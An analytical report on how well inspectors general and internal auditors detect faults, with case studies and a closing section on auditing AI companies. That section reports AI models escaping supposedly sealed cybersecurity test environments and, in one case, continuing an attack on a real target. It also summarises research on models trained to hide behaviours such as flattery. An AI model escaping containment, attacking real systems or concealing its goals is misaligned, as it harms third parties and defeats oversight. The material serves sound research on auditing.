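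IGs also choose most of their discretionary audits, whereas a lottery puts every municipality at risk of one. An IG who always audits the largest programs gives managers of small ones little to fear. But random selection can miss the worst offenders. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled inspections for a random group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The factories' compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than inspectors found when they chose for themselves. An IG with good information about where the problems are might therefore find more of them than a lottery would, but do less to deter managers elsewhere.

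The amount of auditing matters too. Olken compared a 4 percent chance of an audit with near certainty. IGs issue about 2,000 audit and evaluation reports a year for the entire federal government, so no realistic budget increase would make an audit certain for most programs. The Brazilian experiment is a better guide to what a larger IG budget might achieve, though even a 20-percentage-point increase in audit risk would be very large for most programs.

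The experiments also tested only part of an IG's job. Auditors in Indonesia, Brazil and Chile looked for missing money and violations of purchasing rules. None of the studies randomly assigned audits of why a program fails, so they provide no direct evidence on whether advice from such audits works. The auditors did not try to find hidden faults in complex systems either.

An American trial would be possible with federal grants, since grantees are numerous and an IG can announce audits in advance. The IG could tell a random group of grantees to expect an audit, then have a separate team measure missing money and results for every grantee in the trial. If measurements were as noisy as in Java, the trial would need roughly 16,000 projects to detect an effect of 1.5 percentage points, about 34 times as many as Olken's main comparison. Better American records would reduce that number, but a trial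 with a few hundred grantees could easily miss the effect of audits that worked.

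## Case studies of technical safety weaknesses

No experiment has tested whether auditors find hidden faults in complex systems, so the evidence comes from individual cases, mostly in the IGs' own reports. IGs publish technical findings, some about serious dangers, but in most of the cases below, people inside the organization or its contractor knew about the fault before the IG did. The IGs added more by checking whether managers had fixed the fault and by telling the public how serious it was.

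### Lost orders at veterans' hospitals

In October 2020 the veterans' medical center in Spokane, Washington, began using a new electronic health record from Cerner. To order an X-ray or a follow-up visit, a doctor chose a location from a drop-down list. If the software could not match that location to that kind of order, it accepted the order without warning and stored it in an "unknown queue" that hospital staff could not see. By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had failed to reach the departments meant to carry them out, according to VA OIG's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022).

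This case closely resembles the hypothetical hospital whose scheduling software silently drops requests. The IG found no policy or standard on how the record should process orders, so a compliance audit would have had no rule to apply. The IG instead reasoned that safe care depends on reliable and timely processing of orders. The vendor and VA's program managers insisted that the queue was a function of the software, not an error in its code. The IG agreed that the queue worked as intended and changed the word "dysfunction" to "element" in the final report, but still concluded that the design had led to patient harm.

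VA's own staff found the problem four days after the system went live, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled and a radiology technician reported the lost orders. The vendor's service desk found over 2,000 of them the next day. In May 2021 VA's National Center for Patient Safety sent a team to Spokane. The team identified 60 safety concerns and ranked the queue among the three most dangerous. The vendor had known about the queue for much longer, because customers had discussed it on the company's help forum as early as 2014.

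VA's clinicians assessed 1,286 cases and found that lost orders had harmed patients in 149 of them, including two seriously. One homeless patient at risk of suicide was supposed to see a psychiatrist again in four weeks, but the order went into the queue. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line while holding a razor and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. The IG opened its review in February 2022, more than 15 months after the technician's report, and did not independently verify VA's data on these harms.

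The IG contributed most by checking the repair. The vendor had removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. On May 16, the IG's staff ran their own report and found 206 orders still in the queue. On June 23, the head of VA's record program told the IG's leaders that the work was complete and that the queue averaged 28 orders. The IG's staff had checked that morning and found 522. One day's count can differ from an average, but 522 lost orders suggest that the repair was not finished.

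In April 2022 the program's head told Congress that there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients. The IG also found that VA staff had sent the program's head written details of the harm four months earlier.

VA's Deputy Secretary accepted both recommendations but disputed much of the report. He mainly blamed data-entry mistakes and argued that the IG should not have counted the radiology orders, about 77 percent of the total. Excluding them still leaves about 2,500 missing orders. He also asked for a comparison with unfilled orders in the old record system. The IG declined because the old system warns doctors about an invalid order and refuses to accept it. That explains why the old system had no such queue, but VA would still have needed to compare missed care under both systems to know how much less safe the new one was.

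The IG asked VA to review why the vendor had not told it about the queue, to evaluate the queue and the attempted repairs, and to take "action as indicated". VA could do all this while orders still went missing, and it declared the work complete before the IG published its report. The IG rejected VA's plans and kept both recommendations open. A recommendation that no order stay undelivered for more than a day would have been harder to declare complete.

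Neither the early discovery nor the IG's work fixed the system quickly. VA OIG (2024) told Congress that VA's leaders knew in 2021 that users were struggling with the new record system but still introduced it at four more medical centers. After the IG's report, VA said the queue problem was resolved, while the vendor's leaders told Congress that the queue needed further technology updates, as TechNation reported.

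### The Orion heat shield

NASA's IG reported a danger before it had hurt anyone. In December 2022, the Orion capsule returned from the Moon on Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight. Its heat shield should have worn away smoothly as it entered the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 miles per hour, but material cracked and broke off in more than 100 places. The capsule survived, but NASA planned to use the same kind of shield on a flight with four astronauts. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) warns that the shield might not protect a future crew from the heat, and that the debris could make a parachute fail.

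NASA's engineers had found the damage when they inspected the capsule. They also knew that three of the four bolts joining it to the rest of the spacecraft had melted more than expected, and that power switches had opened without a command 24 times during the flight. By the time the IG reported in May 2024, NASA had a team working on the shield and had delayed the next mission, partly because of the damage.

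NASA accepted the IG's six recommendations but complained that the report's tone suggested the IG had discovered the risks. NASA also objected to auditors making engineering recommendations. Its managers had understood that the audit would mainly check compliance with standards, regulations and best practices. They estimated that their staff had spent at least 700 hours on the audit, supplying 617 documents and other products.

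The IG conceded that NASA had identified most of the risks but replied that astronaut safety was well within an IG's role. NASA's objection would be stronger if the auditors had redesigned the shield, since they might later have had to audit their own design. Instead, they mainly recommended that, before launching a crew, NASA understand why the material had broken off, and they left the engineering to NASA.

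The audit also had a serious limit. The IG relied on documents and testimony from NASA's officials and technical experts, and did not review the agency's full post-flight assessment because managers had not finished with it. The IG warned that there might therefore be other risks. Auditors who work from engineers' records can learn what worries the engineers, but they are less likely to find a fault the engineers have missed.

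NASA had disclosed months after the flight that Orion's heat shield had lost more material than expected. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss* reports that the extent of the loss was not public until the IG published photographs in its audit. Nearly four months later, these were still the only images of the shield available, SpaceNews reported. The photographs gave outside engineers some idea of the damage, which they could use to question NASA's plans.

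NASA later traced the damage to gases generated inside the heat shield. The Artemis I capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again, which let pockets of gas build up and crack the material. NASA kept the shield for the next flight, Artemis II, and chose a more direct path home. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called this "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

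The crew landed safely in April 2026. Live Science reported that early inspections found the shield had lost much less material in this way than on Artemis I. Further analysis by NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. The change of path appears to have worked, although one safe landing can't rule out a small risk of disaster. The IG's contribution is much harder to judge, because NASA was already investigating the cause and considering a new path. The published recommendation may have made it harder for NASA to launch without an explanation, but there is no way to observe what NASA would have done without it.

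### Artificial intelligence in patients' records

VA's inspector general examined the department's use of generative AI before anyone had reported harm from it. VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. Task & Purpose reported that VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025. A doctor can paste in a patient's details, ask for a summary and copy the result into the medical record. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the next doctor may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

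The IG began a review that October and sent VA an early warning in January 2026, five months before the final report. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, whose team had investigated the lost orders in Spokane.

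VA had already told its staff in 2023 that generative AI could seriously affect veterans' privacy and safety. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) added evidence that clinical use was getting ahead of the safeguards. It examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and found that 79 were clinical. VA did not evaluate the prompts or their output, and it had no means of tracing AI-generated text in patients' records.

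The IG also noticed that VA had classed a separate AI tool for writing clinical notes as high-impact, but not the chat tools, which staff were using for similar notes. The high-impact classification meant that VA had to test the separate tool before use and provide human oversight. VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the results.

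The IG's evidence doesn't show how often the chat tools make dangerous mistakes. The IG relied on interviews, documents and shared prompts, and cited outside research for the risk of errors and omissions. The finding is about missing safeguards, so it falls between a compliance finding and a technical one. Clinicians could measure the danger directly by comparing each of 200 AI-written notes with the patient's full record. But VA would first have to find the notes, which is difficult because nobody has labeled them.

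The absence of complaints is weak evidence that the chat tools are safe. Vietnam Veterans of America told Task & Purpose that it had received none, but a patient who gets the wrong treatment because of a bad summary would probably never learn that a chat tool had written the summary.

In response to the early warning, VA's patient safety center and AI officials began to communicate more, and VA started working with the Defense Health Agency to let staff report AI-related events in the two agencies' shared patient safety system. In June, VA agreed to consider whether the tools were high-impact and to monitor their risks. It also accepted in principle a recommendation on guidance and oversight. These changes are outputs, and it is too early to tell whether they have made notes more accurate.

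### Faults that IGs examined after a disaster

Other technical findings came too late to prevent harm. Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In June 2020, the Department of Transportation's IG published a timeline of the aircraft's certification. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without sending the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the IG they did not.

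The same IG had criticized the FAA's oversight before the crashes. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and in 2015 the IG reported that the agency was not directing its checks on them to the greatest risks. This was a useful warning about the process, but it could not have identified the problem with the software, because Boeing did not expand what the software could do until 2016.

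The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IG also investigated its own agency after a safety failure. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. Months earlier, the Commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 so that the lid could be checked for cracks, but they let it run until February 2002. The IG concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay. The Commission's leaders disputed that conclusion.

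The crashes exposed the technical fault in one case, and repair workers exposed it in the other. The IGs discovered neither fault, but they explained why regulators that employed many engineers had failed to act in time. Those explanations may help prevent the next accident, but producing them is different from detecting a weakness while it is still hidden.

### Nine years of warnings about waiting times

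An IG can also detect a problem early and repeatedly without getting it fixed. In April 2014, the press reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at VA's Phoenix hospital and that staff had concealed the delays. In May, VA's IG confirmed that 1,700 veterans waiting for a primary care appointment were not on the official waiting list. The IG also found that a sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 115 days for their first appointment, while VA's data showed an average of 24 days.

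The unreliable figures did not surprise the IG, who had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. In 2012, for example, VA claimed that 95 percent of new mental health patients received a full evaluation within 14 days. The IG's staff recalculated the waits and found that 49 percent did. VA's leaders therefore had good evidence two years before the scandal that their figures concealed long delays.

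The 2012 review succeeded in part because it ignored the official measure of waiting time and counted the days from a patient's first request to the evaluation itself, as the auditors did in the hypothetical hospital. Staff had learned to meet VA's target by entering dates that made waits look short. An audit that checked only whether staff had filled in the date field would have found complete records.

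VA's top leadership changed only after Sam Foote, a retired Phoenix doctor who had written to the IG in 2013, took his account to Congress and reporters. The Secretary of Veterans Affairs resigned in May 2014, and in August Congress gave veterans more access to private care. Eighteen IG reports over nine years had not led to these changes. That may reflect weak recommendations and poor follow-up by the IG as well as neglect by VA, but the auditors had found the problem.

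### Documentary and material errors at the FBI

The cases so far concern dangers that an auditor could recognize as important. Auditors may also find hundreds of errors without showing whether any of them matter. The Justice Department IG's reviews of FBI surveillance applications are the best example.

To get a foreign intelligence surveillance order, the FBI must show a secret court probable cause to believe the target is an agent of a foreign power. The target isn't there to contradict the FBI, so the court depends on the FBI to be accurate. The Woods Procedures require an agent to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in the application.

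In 2019 the IG found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The IG then selected 29 other applications to see whether the problem was widespread. At the time, the FBI could not produce Woods files for four of them. The other 25 had apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, with an average of about 20 per application.

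The Justice Department and the FBI checked the 29 applications themselves and told the court about 209 errors. They considered only four of these material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause. A wrong date or a missing document does not necessarily affect that decision. In their reading, agents had kept poor records, but the errors had rarely misled the court.

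The IG disagreed with this emphasis. In a 2021 audit, the IG reported over 400 instances of noncompliance with the Woods Procedures in the same 29 applications and argued that the small number of material errors did not excuse the widespread failure to follow the procedures. They exist to catch mistakes before an application reaches the court. An agent who doesn't check whether a date has support may not check a more damaging claim either. Olken's Indonesian data support this argument, since villages with worse paperwork also had more missing money.

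The same figures can support both readings. Four of the 209 errors were material, or about 2 percent, which makes most of the findings look trivial. But a person under surveillance cares about the whole application, and those four errors could affect as many as four of the 29 applications, or about 14 percent. The Department also judged the importance of its own errors.

A review's method affects which errors auditors can find. A Woods file shows whether a document supports what the FBI told the court, but not whether the FBI left something out. In the Page case, the FBI failed to tell the court that another government agency had approved Page as a contact for several years, which could have innocently explained some of his dealings with Russians. An auditor could have checked every statement in the application against the file and still missed this. The IG's staff found it in a much deeper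 review, examining more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 witnesses.

The two reviews show that an audit office gives up important findings when it chooses breadth over depth. The Woods audit covered 29 applications and found mostly documentary errors, while the Page review covered four and found omissions that mattered. The Page case was unusually controversial, though, so an equally deep review of an ordinary application might find less.

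### What made technical findings possible

The VA office had medical staff for its medical reviews. A separate part of the office handles healthcare inspections, and a physician signed both the report on lost orders and the final report on AI tools. A clinician can see why a missing psychiatric appointment is more urgent than a late fitting for compression socks, whereas an accountant would count each as one undelivered order.

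Medical knowledge is still not enough to assess every kind of system. The January warning on AI lists qualifications in medicine, nursing, psychology, social work, law, public health and business for its nine contributors, but none in computing. Credentials are only a rough guide to skills, but this mix is better suited to reviewing whether VA had safeguards than to testing how the tools fail. NASA's IG avoided this problem by relying on the agency's engineers, but that limited what the audit could find.

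Direct access to data made the largest visible difference. Until March 2022, VA could not generate its own list of orders in the unknown queue and depended on a daily report from the vendor. Once the software could produce that list, the IG's staff could check the queue themselves, and two months later they found that the repair had failed. Without that access, they would have had to rely on the program head's assurance that the queue was nearly empty.

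The same program shows that a legal right to information doesn't help much if auditors can't tell that the information is wrong. Audacy's *Problems continue to plague VA electronic health record rollout, IG says* reports that VA's IG released *Senior Staff Gave Inaccurate Information to OIG Reviewers of Electronic Health Record Training* on the same day as its report on lost orders. VA OIG told the Senate that the leaders responsible for preparing staff for the new system had shown a lack of care and due diligence.

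These offices also started with a result that someone needed, such as an order reaching the right department or a crew returning alive. Checking compliance with a rule would have worked poorly in Spokane, where no relevant rule existed, and in the waiting-time audits, where staff could meet the target on paper. Examining outcomes can expose faults that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Findings about outcomes are also easier to dispute, and VA and NASA disputed them at length.

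Finally, the auditors needed people who already knew something was wrong. A technician reported the lost orders, engineers photographed the heat shield, and a doctor wrote to the IG about Phoenix. An audit office that listens to such people can choose promising subjects without inspecting everything, but it will rediscover faults that insiders know about more often than it finds new ones. Its value depends on whether managers would otherwise have hidden, neglected or underestimated those faults.

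There was little financial reason to do any of this work. VA OIG lists zero questioned costs and zero funds to be put to better use for both the report on lost orders and the final report on AI tools, so neither adds to the 17-to-1 return.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

Several good technical findings do not show that IGs are good at finding technical faults, because case studies include only the faults that somebody has discovered.

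Suppose a hospital network has 100 dangerous software faults. Its staff discover 30. The IG reports 12, including 10 that the staff already knew about, and accidents reveal another five that nobody had noticed. If all 37 known faults became public, the IG would appear to have found 32 percent of the faults (12 of 37), but its true detection rate is 12 percent. It found only two of the 70 faults that the staff had missed, or about 3 percent.

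Accurate case studies can support opposite conclusions about an IG, depending on how the cases were chosen. A researcher who read only the IG's reports would see 12 successes, while one who studied only the five accidents would conclude that the IG had missed everything. The cases above have the same weakness. The Orion and VA reports are included because they contain technical findings, and the 737 MAX is included because it crashed.

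Selection may also cause an office's published technical findings to understate what it has found. IGs withhold the details of many computer security audits, so outsiders can't use them as case studies. A manager may repair a fault as soon as an auditor asks about it, before there is anything to report.

Hindsight is another problem. The 2015 report on the FAA looks like a good prediction because two airliners later crashed. IGs have published many warnings about weak oversight that were not followed by a disaster, and researchers rarely go back to them. If 50 agencies receive much the same warning and one later has an accident, the warning may have been correct for all 50, but it did little to identify which agency would have the accident.

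A small episode at NASA comes closer to a fair test of whether auditors find technical weaknesses. The Artemis I launch blew the elevator doors off the launch tower. NASA called them blast doors, but they were fiberglass doors designed to keep out the wind, and an official told the IG that this was not known before the launch. The IG had audited the development of NASA's mobile launchers and published its report in 2020, more than two years earlier. Auditors reviewing a construction program can hardly test every door, so it would be unfair to call this negligence. Still, both the engineers and the auditors appear to have missed the weakness, which came to light only when the launch blew the doors off. Estimating a detection rate would require a full list of such faults, compiled independently of the auditors.

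## What a dual-reporting audit unit in an AI company would detect

The companies that build the most capable AI models are starting to accept oversight that resembles an IG's. A dual-reporting audit unit in such a company would answer to both the company's managers and its board of directors. It could check whether staff followed the company's safety rules, or look for dangers in the models and the systems around them. No such unit appears to have published its findings. Other evidence comes from outside examinations of AI companies, a containment failure in 2026, and experiments in which researchers hid faults for auditors to find.

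### Schuett's proposal

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that these companies should copy an arrangement that most listed companies already use. He follows the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's standard-setting body, which divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

- The first line provides the product and is responsible for managing its risks.
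- The second line, such as a security or compliance team, supports the first and challenges its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the core business and tells the board whether the company manages its risks well.

The board needs its own source of information because outside directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Suppose the head of risk reports that a new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Internal audit might tell the board that the testers gave up after an hour. The board could then order more tests or replace the executives, which the auditors have no power to do.

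*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a management function that reports directly to the board and has direct access to senior management. This is close to an IG's dual reporting, with the board in place of Congress.

Schuett's auditors would check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework, the document that sets out what it will do before it trains or releases a dangerous model. They would also question the company's evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They might find that the company never tested for a certain danger, or that the people who built the model explained away a worrying result. The auditors could hire outside hackers to test the company's security, and employees could bring them concerns that managers had dismissed.

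Schuett also warns that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the auditors' ability to recognize a bad practice. There is some evidence from other industries that it helps. Studies he cites associate it with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one found that internal audits of information technology can improve security. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place, and a team that is good at catching fraud may not know how to test an AI model.

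### What companies have promised and what the law requires

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The internal team and the committee together roughly match Schuett's proposal.

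Under the accord, both the internal team and the outside auditor are to establish whether controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The queue at the Spokane veterans' hospital worked as intended even though doctors' orders were lost in it. Similarly, an auditor who applies only this criterion could approve a filter that blocks everything on its list even though the list is missing half the dangerous requests. The internal team must also ensure that the company fixes any problems, so it may later have to audit repairs it was responsible for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

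Illinois has gone further with SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

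The Illinois auditor will have some of an IG's advantages. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days. Employees will also be able to report concerns anonymously, and officers and directors will receive summaries every quarter.

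But the required audit is about compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks and must make recommendations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developer's framework must cover subjects such as catastrophic risk assessment, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Because the developer writes the framework, it sets much of the standard for its own audit.

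Suppose one company promises to run 40 named tests before each release and runs 38 of them, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs five. The auditor would find a violation at the first company and perhaps none at the second, although the first tested its model far more thoroughly. Lawyers at both companies would learn to make vaguer promises. An auditor with the required expertise could recommend more than five tests, but the law does not appear to require the developer to run them.

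Gomez and colleagues explain that Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide who does the assessment and how.

Some companies have also brought in outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,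 Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### Compliance findings and technical findings at an AI company

At an AI company, a compliance finding might be that a team skipped a required test or released a model without approval. A technical finding might be that a test can't reveal the danger it is meant to measure, or that a supposedly sealed test environment has a way out. A finding is mixed if, for example, a team skipped a required test and the model has the dangerous ability the test would have revealed.

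Suppose a company's framework requires a test of hacking ability before each release. Auditors checking whether the team followed this rule find that it ran the test, recorded that the model completed 3 of 20 tasks, and signed the form two days late. If the auditors also check whether the test achieved its purpose, they give the model better tools and more time, and it completes 12. The compliance check alone would have found only the late signature and missed that the model is much more dangerous than the company thought.

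METR has already reported a related kind of finding. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. In one section of the February 2026 report, it argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, a judgment a reviewer can only make by understanding the subject. METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or show that the models were dangerous.

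Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company would have passed an audit that only checked whether it had classifiers. An auditor who regularly sent requests designed to trigger them might have discovered the gap within weeks, but only if one of those requests fell into it.

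Technical auditors can also share the company's blind spots. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that making evaluations informative beyond the settings researchers test is very difficult. Auditors who rerun a company's test and get the same score have confirmed the score, but the test may still poorly predict what the model does when customers use it.

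### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company measures hacking ability by having models attack fictional targets, and an outside partner provided the test environments in these cases. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and neither company knew.

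The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them. The two victims it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

A checklist audit could easily have missed the problem. The auditor might have asked whether the tests had a written plan and whether the instructions described the environment. Both answers could have been yes, and the auditor would then have filed the instructions, including the false statement about internet access, as evidence of good practice.

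Reading a sample of the records would probably not have helped either. A random sample of 200 of the 141,006 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the six. The auditor would have had to read about 15,400 runs for an even chance of including one, and about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Software can search that many records, but a person has to specify what it should look for.

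A technical auditor could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. A successful connection would have exposed the fault before any model attacked anyone. This would have worked only if the auditor had access to the partner's environment and tested it in the configuration the models later used. Anthropic lists checks of internet access, live monitoring and a more thorough review of the records among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

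With a better rule, the compliance auditor could have caught it too. If the company had required staff to attempt a connection from each environment before using it and save the result, the auditor would have noticed the missing result. How much a checklist audit can detect therefore depends on whether an engineer who understood the danger helped write the checklist.

Neither kind of audit would likely have caught the fault behind OpenAI's incident, because the models escaped their environment by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. The environment could have passed a connection test on the morning of the escape.

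The connection test also wouldn't have revealed how the models would behave once they left the test environment. One model recognized that its target was real and continued the attack. Another considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Auditors could test for this behavior, but they would first have to anticipate that a model might leave its test environment without knowing it.

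In the VA and NASA cases, employees had noticed the fault before the IG did. Here, nobody inside either company knew about the fault, so no whistleblower could have come forward. To find it, an auditor would have had to test the environment without a tip, or read about another company's accident and ask whether the same thing could happen at their own. Anthropic did the second itself, but an audit unit could have done it up to three months earlier.

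### Experiments with hidden faults

Researchers can learn how well auditors find technical faults by planting some. In an experiment published in 2025, Marks and coauthors trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had teams of auditors who didn't know what it was look for it. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could tell whether a team had found it, which nobody can do with an IG's audit of a real program. However, one planted objective isn't enough to estimate a general detection rate.

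Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The auditor investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools.

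| What the auditor could use | Investigations with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation plus records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

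Even with the best tools, about four in ten investigations produced no correct guess. Allowing ten guesses also makes the results look better than they would in a company, where an auditor who reports ten problems, only one of them real, sends engineers looking for nine that don't exist. Every target had something wrong with it, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would flag a harmless model.

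The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. The best tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time when the models had been trained on documents describing the behavior and taught to conceal it with the weaker of two methods. Its advantage was much smaller for models that had learned from examples of the behavior, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger concealment training. A company's real faults mostly arise by accident, and nobody knows which of these cases they resemble.

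Tools that inspected or changed the models' internal activity raised the average success rate in one group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they never matched the best external tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes hardly used a tool, couldn't separate useful signs from noise, or had the right evidence but failed to draw the conclusion.

These results come from one fairly small AI auditor and an older target model, so a good human team or a stronger AI might do better. The benchmark is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting what an audit unit would find.

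### Planting faults to measure an audit unit

A company could run a similar test on its own auditors. Suppose the board's audit committee has a small team plant 20 skipped approvals in the records and 20 technical faults in copies of the company's systems. The faults might include a log that stops recording or a supposedly sealed environment with an open connection to a harmless server. Only the committee has the list of what was planted. If the audit unit finds 16 of the skipped approvals and 4 of the technical faults, its estimated detection rates are 80 and 20 percent.

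Counts of IGs' findings can't show whether the auditors are biased or the agencies break a lot of rules. In a test with equal numbers of each kind of planted fault, a difference between detection rates of 80 and 20 percent must come from the auditors or from how hard the faults are to find. Forty faults are enough to detect a difference this large, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 58 to 92 percent and 8 to 42 percent. They are too few to detect a modest improvement from one year to the next.

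The company can also use the rate to estimate how many real faults the auditors miss. If they find 40 percent of planted technical faults and also report 12 real ones, the company probably has about 30 real ones (12 ÷ 0.4), of which 18 are still hidden. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. The estimate may also depend on the planting method, since the same behaviors in AuditBench were easy or hard to find depending on how the researchers had planted them.

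Planting faults is risky because someone may forget to remove one, or an attacker may find it before the auditors do. Planting them in copies of systems reduces the risk but makes the test less realistic. Staff might also dismiss a real fault as one of the auditors' tests.

### Comparing what two teams find

A company can also estimate how many faults its auditors miss by having two teams examine the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults (6 of 12). If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 imply a total of 30. The general formula is:

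estimated total = faults found by team A × faults found by team B ÷ faults found by both

The first team's estimated detection rate is then 12 out of 30, or 40 percent, and the second team's is 50 percent. Together they found 21 different faults, so about 9 remain undetected. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

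The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that the faults stay the same while they work. It also assumes that each reported fault is real and that someone can tell when two differently worded findings describe the same one. Most importantly, it assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team, which is false if some faults are easier to find than others.

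Suppose a system has 10 obvious faults and 90 obscure ones, and two audit teams each find 80 percent of the obvious faults and 5 percent of the obscure ones. On average, each team finds 12.5 faults, and about 6.6 of them are found by both. The capture-recapture formula, which multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap, gives an estimated total of about 24 faults instead of 100. Each team therefore appears to find 53 percent of the faults but finds only 12.5 percent. A company that relied on this estimate would greatly underestimate how many obscure faults remain.

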